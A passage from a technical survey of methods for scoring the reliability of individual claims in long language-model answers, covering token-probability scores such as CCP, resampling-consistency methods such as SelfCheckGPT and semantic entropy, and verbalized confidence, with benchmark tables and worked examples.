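Ignoring neutral candidates also has a drawback. Suppose that after "for which she" the model gives "won" a probability of only 0.10, and all the other candidates are neutral. The CCP of "won" is then 1. This is right if "won" had a low probability only because the sentence could have turned to many other topics. But the probability may also have been low because the model had little evidence that Vermaas won anything, and CCP is 1 in both cases. CCP should therefore work better on details with clear competing answers, such as dates and places, than on events that never happened.

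### Results on biographies

To test the scores, Fadeeva and colleagues had seven models write biographies of 100 people in each of four languages. They used GPT-4 to split the answers into claims. FActScore labelled the English claims, and people labelled samples in the other languages. The table shows the AUROC for each score:

| Language and model | CCP | Product | Perplexity | Maximum entropy |
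|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| English, Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| English, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

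CCP came first in every row. This consistency is stronger evidence for CCP than any single difference, since the reported margins of error were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. For the two OpenAI models, CCP's lead was within those margins.

The AUROC of 0.66 was modest, since a false claim still scores higher than a true one in about a third of pairs. On Mistral 7B, where 29% of claims were false, the PR-AUC for finding false claims was 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.29 expected from random flagging. Jais 13B in English had a similar PR-AUC of 0.33, but this was a larger improvement over random flagging because only 16% of its claims were false.

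Errors in the labels probably lowered these figures. FActScore's labels matched human labels on only 77% of a sample of 100 Vicuna claims. Against the human labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 on that sample, compared with 0.67 for the product and 0.72 for FActScore itself, though 100 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

These results date from 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old. The people in the English biographies were also famous, so the test shows little about obscure subjects such as Vermaas.

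### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also changed one part of CCP at a time, using Vicuna's English biographies. The standard version had an AUROC of 0.66.

The context given to the entailment model mattered most. AUROC fell to 0.64 when the model was given only the two words being compared, and to 0.59, lower than for the raw product, when it was given the whole sentence up to the word. The whole-sentence versions shared so much text that the model tended to classify them as agreeing, whatever the replaced word was. The best context was the earlier words of the same claim, so CCP depends on how words are matched to claims as well as on how the answer is split into claims.

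Including function words reduced AUROC to 0.63. Skipping them did not help the raw product of token probabilities, which scored 0.59 without function words and 0.60 with them.

Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02, and using more than about eight brought no further gain. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did about as well as one with 350 million. Replacing the product over words with an average or a minimum lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, well within the margin of error.

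*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a single position where probability goes to contradicting words can pull the whole product towards zero. This is useful when the word is a wrong year, but a single entailment error has the same effect. Long claims are also still penalised for their length, since ten content words with a CCP of 0.95 each give a score of only 0.60.

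Even so, CCP's performance seems to drop less than the raw product's as outputs get longer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) scored whole outputs and measured how well each method identified the poor ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The product fell from 0.71 on the shortest outputs (one or two characters) to 0.26 on the longest (more than 210 characters), while CCP fell from 0.59 to 0.36.

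### Later token-based scores

Two other methods change how much each word counts. *SAR* (Shifting Attention to Relevance) multiplies a token's negative log-probability by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is removed. *Focus* scores only keywords such as names and nouns. It adjusts the probabilities for how rare each word is in ordinary text, then combines each keyword's log-probability with the entropy. Finally, it adds a penalty for uncertainty in earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention to them (how strongly it draws on each one).

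Two later benchmarks give conflicting results on how these methods compare with CCP. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labelled short phrases in 157 ChatGPT biographies and scored them with Llama 3 8B. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families on factual questions in English, French, German and Spanish.

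| Score | AUROC in Yeh and colleagues | AUROC in *MUCH* |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Focus | 0.78 | not tested |

The *MUCH* result is better evidence about CCP than the other test, in which Llama scored text that ChatGPT had written. Llama's probabilities there showed how likely Llama would have been to write those words. The LM-Polygraph benchmark criticizes this kind of test because the scoring model might have written something quite different. Yeh and colleagues also counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as true. This favours Focus, which gives such words a score of zero and so gets many easy comparisons right. Padding with trivial claims would have a similar effect.

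In their examples of errors, Focus flagged names such as "A Bronx Tale" even when they were correct. SAR underrated the importance of "Santa Cruz" because removing either word alone barely changes the meaning of the sentence. Raw probabilities were also systematically misleading, since false phrases were most common at the ends of sentences, where the scoring models were most confident.

The answers in *MUCH* were short, averaging about 25 tokens and four claims. *MUCH* also kept only answers on which two GPT models agreed about every claim, which removed many ambiguous cases and probably raised all the scores. Even with this filtering, CCP found only 23.5% of the false claims when its threshold was strict enough for 80% of its flags to be correct.

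Another problem was speed, since in this test the entailment model took longer than writing the answers. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replace it with word statistics from Wikipedia. The idea is that rival facts tend to appear in the same surroundings. When a model hesitates between "699" and "499" in a price, both numbers usually have the same kinds of words next to them. "An" and "the" have different neighbours. For two candidate tokens i and j, the method compares the sets N_i and N_j of their most frequent neighbours:

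non-contradiction(i, j) = 1 − |N_i ∩ N_j| / min(|N_i|, |N_j|)

If each set has four neighbours and three are shared, the non-contradiction value is 0.25, which indicates a likely contradiction. In a check on 100 pairs, synonyms had substantially higher values than words that were only related, although synonyms might also be expected to share neighbours.

The method then combines these values with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues λ_i:

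uncertainty = −Σ_i λ_i × log λ_i

This is high only when the model spreads its probability over several candidates and those candidates contradict one another.

Across 16 models, CCP still had the highest AUROC, but the new method was more precise among the claims ranked most likely to be false, which matters for a tool that shows only a few warnings. At thresholds that find up to 20% of the false claims, an average of 78% of its flags were correct, compared with 69% for CCP. The researchers chose the best settings for each method on the same 698 labelled answers, so the figures may be too high, though the new method remained competitive on a larger set without further tuning. Most of its performance comes from ordinary entropy. Its PR-AUC over all thresholds was 0.452 with the probabilities alone and 0.476 with the Wikipedia statistics added.

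*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) turns each claim into questions and applies existing scores to the short answers instead of the long one. *IUQ* (2026) does something similar, computing entropy from the token probabilities of the short answers. For the claim about Utrecht, the question might be "Where did Ilse Vermaas study?" The question fixes the topic and the answer is only a few tokens long, which removes much of the noise that CCP is meant to filter out. However, the model has to generate more text for every claim.

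### When the probabilities are not available

The product and perplexity use only the probability of each token in the answer, while entropy and CCP also need the probabilities of alternative tokens. OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token when Fadeeva and colleagues ran their tests, and they suggest this limit may explain the weak results for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The limit on alternatives is now less of a problem than models that return no token probabilities at all. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano. That model is not a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, which was active in March 2026, another user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support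 token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them from those models only with reasoning switched off, and got an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, on Google's forum, a user reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a similar request. These are individual reports about particular versions, so developers should test the exact model and settings before choosing a token-based score.

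Focus also needs attention weights, which common fast implementations of attention do not store. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of both their benchmarks for this reason.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes training an open model to imitate a closed one, then using the open model's probabilities. This could reduce the mismatch that arises when an unrelated model scores the text. But the quality of the scores depends on how closely the open model imitates the closed one, and a model's style is easier to imitate than its uncertainty about little-known subjects.

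### When the model is sure of something false

Better access to token probabilities cannot help when a model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong fact. If it gives "Utrecht" 0.97 and "Amsterdam" 0.01, and no other candidate is a rival, CCP is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, even though the claim is false. A model can be this confident because its training data repeated an error, or because the facts changed after its training ended.

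Fadeeva and colleagues list examples of CCP succeeding and failing. Its scores, expressed as confidence, were appropriately low (0.18) for a wrong death date for the writer Marie Stopes, but high (0.86) for the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the human annotators had marked as false. CCP also gave almost zero confidence to the true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute.

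Reasoning may make the problem worse. Amit and colleagues found that on tasks with a single correct output, reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This held for models trained to reason and for those prompted to work step by step. A newer model may therefore make fewer errors, but its token probabilities may be less useful for finding the errors that remain.

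## Agreement across resampled answers

The scores in the previous section all come from one pass through one answer. Resampling means giving the model the same prompt several more times, in separate conversations, and measuring how often each claim reappears. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models that don't return token probabilities.

The premise is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned but invents different details each time it guesses. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", most of the probability should go to "footballer", so nearly every new answer will call Messi a footballer. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread across many professions, so the new answers will differ.

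Resampling also works when answers word the same claim differently. A method that compares meanings counts "was a botanist" and "was a plant scientist" as support for the same claim, so nobody has to list the paraphrases in advance.

### The first method: SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT starts with an answer generated at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. The model then writes 20 more answers at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities as they are. The method compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 new ones and averages the results. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one new answer at a time and judges whether it supports the sentence:

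inconsistency(i) = (1/N) × Σ_n x_i^n

Here N is the number of new answers, and x_i^n is 0 if answer n supports sentence i, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judging model outputs anything other than yes or no.

Manakul and his colleagues tested this and four other comparison methods on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73%. The table shows each method's PR-AUC for finding sentences with any error, and for the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not invented throughout.

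| How the method scores a sentence | Any error | Entirely invented |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best score on each task) | 0.875 | 0.389 |
| Frequency of its rarest word in the new answers | 0.856 | 0.410 |
| Similarity to the nearest sentence in each new answer | 0.820 | 0.460 |
| Multiple-choice questions about it, with each new answer as the source | 0.843 | 0.401 |
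| Entailment model | 0.925 | 0.452 |
| Language model as judge | 0.934 | 0.532 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because errors were so common. Those in the second are clearly better than the scores from token probabilities, but still leave much room for error. Counting words worked surprisingly well, although it treats synonyms as different words. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) addresses this by adding the frequencies of words with very similar meanings.

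SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, but most later methods can also score single claims. Bouchard and colleagues sort them into four families by what they compare, using "unit" to mean either a sentence or a claim:

| Family | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Unit-response | The claim with each new answer as a whole |
| Matched-unit | The claim with the most similar claim in each new answer |
| Graph-based | The claim with all the answers and, through them, with all the other claims |
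| Unit-QA (question-based) | Several answers to a question about the claim |

### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The simplest score is *claim-response entailment*, the average probability that a new answer implies the claim:

confidence(c) = (1/m) × Σ_j p_implies(y_j, c)

Here c is the claim, y_j is the j-th new answer and m is the number of new answers. For example, take the false claim that Ilse Vermaas studied at Utrecht University. Suppose that five new biographies contain the following statements about her education, and that an entailment model returns these probabilities:

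| New answer | Implies | Neutral | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She studied botany at Utrecht University | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2. She took her degree at the University of Amsterdam | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 3. A graduate of Utrecht, she loved mosses from childhood | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 4. (Nothing about her education) | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 5. She read biology at Leiden University | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

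The average of the "implies" column is 0.39. A language model that answered only yes or no would probably mark answers 1 and 3 as supporting the claim, for a score of 2/5, or 0.40.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, use a slightly different formula. They found that comparing long answers with each other as wholes made every pair look similar, so their method, like SelfCheckGPT, checks one sentence at a time against each new answer. A variant called LUQ-ATOMIC does the same with claims. Both leave out the neutral class:

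agreement(y_j, c) = p_implies / (p_implies + p_contradicts)

For the Utrecht claim, the five values are 0.99, 0.02, 0.98, 0.38 and 0.02, with an average of 0.48.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged LUQ's sentence scores over whole biographies, higher uncertainty correlated with lower accuracy in all six models, with coefficients ranging from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Biographies of people who appear more often in Wikipedia were both more accurate and less uncertain, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between famous and obscure people. LUQ-ATOMIC did better than the sentence version, which fits the general advantage of smaller units.

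### What silence should count as

Answer 4 doesn't mention where Vermaas studied. Its support for the claim is almost zero (0.03) under claim-response entailment but almost full (0.95) under a third formula, *non-contradiction*, which is one minus the probability of contradiction. Over the five answers, non-contradiction gives the false Utrecht claim a score of 0.65.

LUQ's formula gives answer 4 a value of 0.38, which is close to arbitrary. The formula drops the 0.92 for "neutral", so the value depends only on the two small numbers that are left. If the entailment model had returned 0.05 for "implies" and 0.03 for "contradicts", the value would have been 0.63, although the answer would still contain nothing about her education.

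Zhang and colleagues say they measured entailment rather than contradiction because an answer can be irrelevant to a claim without contradicting it. This is a good reason, but it has no effect on their formula, which leaves out the neutral class. The two remaining probabilities add up to one, so low entailment always means high contradiction. A method has to keep the neutral class in the calculation to treat irrelevant answers as lack of support.

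The difference between entailment and non-contradiction matters most for invented events. Vermaas never won a medal, but a biography that omits the medal will rarely contradict the claim that she won one. If one new answer repeats the claim and four omit it, non-contradiction gives it a score close to 1, while entailment gives about 0.2. Averaging only over the answers that address the claim would also give it a score close to 1, based on a single answer.

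In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, plain entailment ranked claims better than non-contradiction in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.09 AUROC. But when they averaged the claim scores to rate whole answers on science and geography, non-contradiction correlated better with accuracy for all five models.

### Matching claims to their nearest counterparts

An entailment model can miss a short statement in a long answer. *Matched-unit* scoring tries to prevent this by splitting the new answers as well. It compares the claim with every piece of a new answer and keeps only the highest value:

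confidence(c) = (1/m) × Σ_j max_{c′ ∈ y_j} agreement(c′, c)

In answer 1, the closest match to the Utrecht claim is the statement about studying botany there, and the rest of the biography has no effect. A variant called LUQ-PAIR matches sentences in this way, and Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently improved on their original method. Bouchard and colleagues found no consistent advantage to matching sentences, and did not test the method on claims because it would require too many comparisons.

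Matching works especially badly with non-contradiction. Almost every biography contains a statement that doesn't contradict the claim simply because it is unrelated, such as a date of birth. The highest value is therefore close to 1 for true and false claims alike. On science and geography, this combination had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 for sentences, which is no better than guessing.

### Graphs of claims and answers

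When a checker returns only yes or no, five answers allow only six possible scores, so many claims tie. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, use the connections between claims to separate them:

1. Generate one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1.
2. Split the answers into claims and merge these into one list without repeats.
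3. Ask a language model whether each answer supports each claim, and draw a link wherever it does.
4. Score each claim by how central it is in the resulting network.

The simplest measure of centrality is the number of links a claim has. Divided by the number of answers, this is the yes-or-no count from the earlier example. *Closeness centrality* also takes into account how far the claim is from everything else in the network. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, the highest possible score is 1:

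closeness(c) = (m + 2(k − 1)) / Σ_v dist(c, v)

Here m is the number of answers, k is the number of distinct claims, and dist(c, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from claim c to v, which is an answer or another claim. The numerator is the smallest possible sum of these distances, reached when c is one link from every answer and two links from every other claim.

Suppose the five biographies of Vermaas contain ten distinct claims, and all five imply that she was a botanist. Answers 1 and 3 support the false claim about Utrecht, and answers 2 and 4 support the true claim that she catalogued mosses, so both claims have a count of 0.40. But the two answers that mention Utrecht contain four of the other nine claims, while the two that mention the catalogue contain seven.

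Each claim is one step from an answer that supports it and three steps from any other answer. It is two steps from a claim that appears in the same answer and four from any other claim. The total distance is 39 for the Utrecht claim and 33 for the claim about the mosses. Closeness is the smallest possible total, 23, divided by the claim's total distance. This gives 23/39 = 0.59 for Utrecht and 23/33 = 0.70 for the mosses, so the true claim, the one about the mosses, ranks first.

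Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to be farther from other claims. With five answers per person, scoring claims by closeness raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.81 to 0.84 for GPT-4, from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Llama 3. Other measures of centrality were less useful. Betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through a claim, had a lower AUROC than the simple count in every test.

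Bouchard and colleagues found almost no advantage for graphs over claim-response entailment, probably because they averaged entailment probabilities, which rarely tie, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared closeness with a yes-or-no count. Jiang and colleagues also raised the AUROC on these biographies by 0.02 to 0.04 when they added the model's stated confidence to the count, partly to break ties, which is consistent with this explanation. If the checker returns probabilities, a graph is probably not worth the extra work.

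### Turning claims into questions

The methods so far depend on whether the new answers happen to mention the claim, whereas question-based methods use direct questions about it. The best known is the long-text version of *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They designed it to detect only one kind of hallucination, arbitrary false statements that they call "confabulations".

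For each claim, a language model writes a question to which the claim would be the answer. The original model then answers the question several times. The method groups answers that imply one another and calculates how widely they spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k × log p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. For the Utrecht claim, the question could be "Where did Ilse Vermaas study?" If three answers name Amsterdam, one Utrecht and one Leiden, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

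Bouchard and colleagues generalize this method to other measures of agreement between the answers. Their formula compares the answers only with one another, not with the original claim. If all five answers named Amsterdam, they would agree perfectly, and the false claim about Utrecht would get the highest possible confidence score.

A more basic problem is that many atomic claims have no suitable question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers. Suppose the model answers "comedian" twice and "actress", "writer" and "presenter" once each. All five answers are correct, but their entropy is 1.33, which is higher than the entropy for the false claim about Utrecht.

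Other questions about the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor also have problems. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" suggests its own answer. Bouchard and colleagues instructed their question-writing model not to write yes–no questions or questions that contain facts from the claim.

A whole sentence that lists all five professions is easier to turn into a question because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. This helps explain why question-based scoring usually worked better on sentences than on claims in their tests, although sentences are harder to score by other methods. Farquhar and colleagues also split text into larger units and reported better results.

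### Checking the answers against the claim

*IUQ* (short for interrogative uncertainty quantification) combines agreement between long answers with questions about each claim. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes five long answers at temperature 1, and a count shows how many of them support each claim.
2. The same model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times, without seeing the long answer.
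3. The model estimates how far these short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it, as a percentage. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's "faithfulness".
4. Low faithfulness reduces confidence in the claim and, to a lesser extent, in the claims after it.

In one test, Llama 3.3 wrote five answers about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of them wrongly described him as an Irish architect, so that claim had an agreement score of 0.60. When asked separately for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. This lowered the claim's faithfulness to 0.17 and so reduced confidence in it.

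The same answer credited Byrne with an invented architecture award. When asked about his awards, the model named different ones. A person can win several awards, so these did not contradict the claim, and its faithfulness score was fairly high, at 0.72. But none of the other long answers mentioned the award, so its agreement score was only 0.20. The two checks caught different errors.

Looking for contradictions rather than identical answers should make claims like the one about Ryan less of a problem. But this relies on the model to judge what counts as a contradiction. In the Byrne example, the model treated "civil engineer" as a complete contradiction of "architect", although one person can be both.

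The researchers tested six models on 50 people and on 50 topics from LongFact, a set of questions on subjects such as history and science. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the short answers' token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Count of supporting long answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

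The gains over the count are modest, and 50 subjects per dataset is a small sample. For GPT-4o on biographies, IUQ was no better than closeness centrality. Most of the gain seems to come from the questions rather than from lowering confidence in later claims. In a test on four of the models, the average AUROC on biographies was 0.825 for the count, 0.849 for the method without lowering confidence in later claims, and 0.856 for the full method.

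### How many answers, and how varied

Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one new answer to three raised the AUROC of claim-response scores by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Manakul and colleagues also found diminishing returns. With ChatGPT as the judge, the correlation between their passage scores and human ratings was 0.765 with four new answers and 0.783 with 20.

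Jiang and colleagues found larger gains. Going from five answers to ten raised the AUROC of the simple count by 0.02 to 0.03 in all six of their tests, including a rise from 0.812 to 0.839 for GPT-4 on biographies. Their totals include the original answer, so they started with only four new ones. They also used yes-or-no judgements, which benefit more from extra answers because the added judgements break ties. Five new answers are a sensible default with entailment probabilities, but ten may be worthwhile with a checker that returns only yes or no.

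Sampling five answers gives only a rough score for any single claim. If a model repeats a fact in 80% of its answers, there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer of the five will contain it, giving a score of 0.60 or lower.

Counting the original answer also makes scores harder to interpret, because that answer always supports its own claims. With five answers in total, a claim that no other answer repeats scores 0.20 rather than 0. In the Byrne example, two of the other four answers described him as an architect, so the score without the original would have been 0.50 rather than 0.60.

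The other choice is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

In an earlier example, a model gave "Utrecht" a probability of 0.50, "Amsterdam" 0.30 and "Leiden" 0.15. If the remaining 0.05 belongs to one other university, the probability of "Utrecht" is 0.68 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.38 at a temperature of 2. At temperatures near zero, almost every new answer would name Utrecht, so the false claim would look certain. At high temperatures, answers would start to vary even on facts that the model has learned well.

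Manakul and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and *IUQ* all used new answers generated at temperature 1 in their tests. This temperature leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so the share of answers that contain a claim estimates how likely the model is to make it. There is little evidence that temperature 1 is the best choice. Bouchard and colleagues used a single temperature and warn that others could change the results.

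Some models' answers also vary less than others' when resampled. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, produced the fewest new claims relative to the length of its original answers. The researchers found that this did not make the scores meaningfully worse.

### Repeated errors and rare facts

Resampling measures what a model tends to write, which is not always what is true. In the previous section's example of a confident error, the model gave "Utrecht" a probability of 0.97. If each new answer says where Vermaas studied, and names Utrecht with the same probability, there is an 86% chance that all five will repeat the error. The false claim would then have a score close to 1. Sampling more answers would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes the mistake.

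Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LUQ can fail when a model has learned more false than true information about a subject. Asking direct questions helps only if the model's short answers differ from its long ones, as they did for Byrne. If the model had called him an architect in the short answers too, IUQ would not have flagged the claim. Graphs can even make repeated errors look more reliable, because a false claim in a coherent but invented life story appears beside many other claims.

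The opposite problem affects true details that a model seldom mentions, such as Ronald Wayne's sale of his stake in Apple in the earlier example. Suppose a model has learned that Vermaas catalogued mosses but includes this in only one biography in five. Five new answers would then have about a 33% chance of all omitting it, in which case claim-response entailment would give the claim a score close to zero.

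Such omissions are common because a short answer has room for only some of what a model could write. The biographies in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues averaged fewer than 100 words. For each model, the ten new answers together contained about three times as many distinct claims as the original, so many claims must have been missing from most answers.

A low score can therefore mean that the model invented a detail or that the original prompt didn't require it. A direct question, such as "What did Ilse Vermaas catalogue?", can help to distinguish the two. If the model consistently answered that she catalogued mosses, that would be evidence that the detail was not a random invention, but it would not show that the detail was true.

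## Asking the model how sure it is of each claim

The direct questions in the previous section were about the subject, such as where Vermaas studied. A system can also show the model the claim itself and ask whether it is true. The model can reply with a verdict, whose probability a program reads, or write out its confidence as a number.

### Three ways to ask

*P(True)* comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Once the answer is finished, a program asks about each claim in turn:

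> Here is a claim about the botanist Ilse Vermaas: "Vermaas studied at Utrecht University." Is it (A) true or (B) false? Reply with one letter.

The program reads the probabilities of both letters rather than the letter the model chooses. If "A" has 0.54, "B" has 0.36 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, P(True) is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. Because the reply has only two forms, the many possible wordings of the claim no longer lower its score. If the model doesn't return token probabilities, the program can repeat the question and count how often the reply is "true".

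A program can also ask afterwards for a number, a procedure called post-hoc verbalized confidence:

> Claim: Ilse Vermaas studied at Utrecht University. How likely is it that this is true? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

With inline verbalized confidence, the model scores each statement as it writes:

> Write a short biography of Ilse Vermaas. End every sentence with a score in brackets, from 0 (almost certainly false) to 10 (almost certainly true).

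A model asked to score its claims as it writes might produce "She studied at Utrecht University (6)". This method needs no separate questions, but each score covers a whole sentence unless the prompt asks for one claim at a time. Asking for scores within the answer may also change what the model writes, whereas questions asked afterwards leave the answer unchanged.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Jiang and colleagues call a score "in-line" when the model generates it while splitting a finished answer into claims. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, use "P(True)" for a number the model writes in a second reply, rather than one calculated from token probabilities.

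### Judging a claim alone or inside the answer

When a model judges a claim alone, it has only the claim's wording and what it learned in training. Including the answer in the prompt restores the context, but the surrounding text can make an error look plausible. If the biography later mentions Vermaas's professors in Utrecht, the false claim about her university fits the rest of the text, which may be part of the reason the model gives it a high score.

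In the comparison described earlier from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, adding the passage or prompt usually improved the ranking and never worsened it. A reasonable compromise is to include the paragraph but tell the model not to rely on it alone, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did in *LoVeC* for the untrained methods they tested.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were worse at sorting right answers from wrong ones when they had written the answers themselves than when a smaller model had. As a remedy, they tried showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them. For the Utrecht claim, the prompt would list the statements about Vermaas's education from the other biographies. Showing the samples clearly improved P(True) on short answers but helped less on long ones, which in their tests were computer programs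 and worked solutions to maths problems.

### Early results on short answers

In the same study, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Models trained on human feedback, the step that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, also had badly calibrated probabilities until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

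This raised the question of whether a chat model's stated numbers might be better than its probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models on three sets of short questions: trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5, where lower is better:

| Source of the score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
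|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probabilities, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated probabilities were also better calibrated for GPT-4. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped most on the harder questions, probably because the model had to produce alternative answers before it gave any probabilities. Asking it to reason step by step did not help.

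Most of the models didn't return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples. Their study is therefore less direct evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities than people who cite it often suggest. Stated confidence also mainly improved calibration. On TriviaQA, a measure of how well the scores picked out the right answers rose only from 0.869 to 0.879 with one guess. The researchers noted that they had not tested long answers.

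### Results on long answers

Jiang and colleagues tested three procedures on claims from paragraphs by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The table gives the AUROC for each model in that order:

| Procedure | Biographies | PopQA (people, places, films and other subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Number given while splitting the answer | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Phrase chosen afterwards | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.64 / 0.66 |
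| P(True), estimated from ten replies | 0.61 / 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.57 |

Counting agreeing answers did better in all six cases. The scores the model gave while splitting an answer into claims were close to guessing, but the prompt may be part of the reason. It reserved 1 for obvious facts and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. That scale measures how well known a fact is more than whether the claim is true. Ties probably hurt the results for P(True), since the researchers estimated it from only ten replies.

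To express its confidence afterwards, the model picked one of six phrases, from "no chance (0%)" to "almost certain (100%)". This method was the most reliable of the three on these two datasets, but on a third, Natural Questions, its AUROC was below 0.5 for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The automatic labels for Natural Questions contained more errors, so that result is weaker evidence than the others.

Newer models may do better. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. Five contradicted claims are far too few for a precise estimate, and a list of five facts chosen by the model is easier to score than ordinary prose. The labels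 also had to be checked carefully, since the researchers overturned 15 of the 20 contradictions reported by an automatic judge.

The same study found that a model's stated confidence depends on how the question is worded. On 99 trivia questions, the researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers, depending on the model and the wording. A system that uses stated confidence therefore needs retesting whenever its prompt changes.

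### How a scoring rule rewards accurate numbers

Because prompting gives uneven results, several researchers have trained models to give more accurate confidence estimates. The training needs a reward that is highest when the estimate matches the chance that the claim is true. Formulas with this property, such as the Brier score, are called *proper scoring rules*.

Suppose that 70% of the claims of a certain kind are true and the model gives them all the confidence q. The average Brier penalty is

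0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

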